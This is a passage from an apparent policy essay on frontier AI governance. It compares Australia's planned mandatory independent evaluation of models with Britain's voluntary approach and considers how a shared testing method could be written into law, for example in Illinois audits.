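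Australia's plan could do more to make risk assessments comparable. On 10 November the government announced that it would require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce this and five other duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical help. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan does not yet have a draft law, a start date or a threshold for which models it would cover.

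The Australian regulator wouldn't have to bargain for access if it had a legal right to evaluate models. It could run the same test on every frontier model sold in the country and publish the scores, including those of companies that refuse to join a consortium. Developers might respond by delaying releases in Australia, which is a small market for them. A threat to do so would be less credible if several countries shared a test and recognised each other's results.

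Britain hasn't gone this far. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British rules. The UK's AI Security Institute is working on a voluntary alternative. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with companies to develop shared technical practices that could later inform formal standards, and says the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

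If the Authority produces a good method, legislators could also adopt it. American states and cities routinely adopt the privately written electrical code that the steel makers fought over, which turns a voluntary standard into law. Illinois has until 2028 to name a common test for its audits. If Illinois chose the Authority's test, developers outside the Authority would have to take it too, which would give them good reason to demand a vote on its contents.
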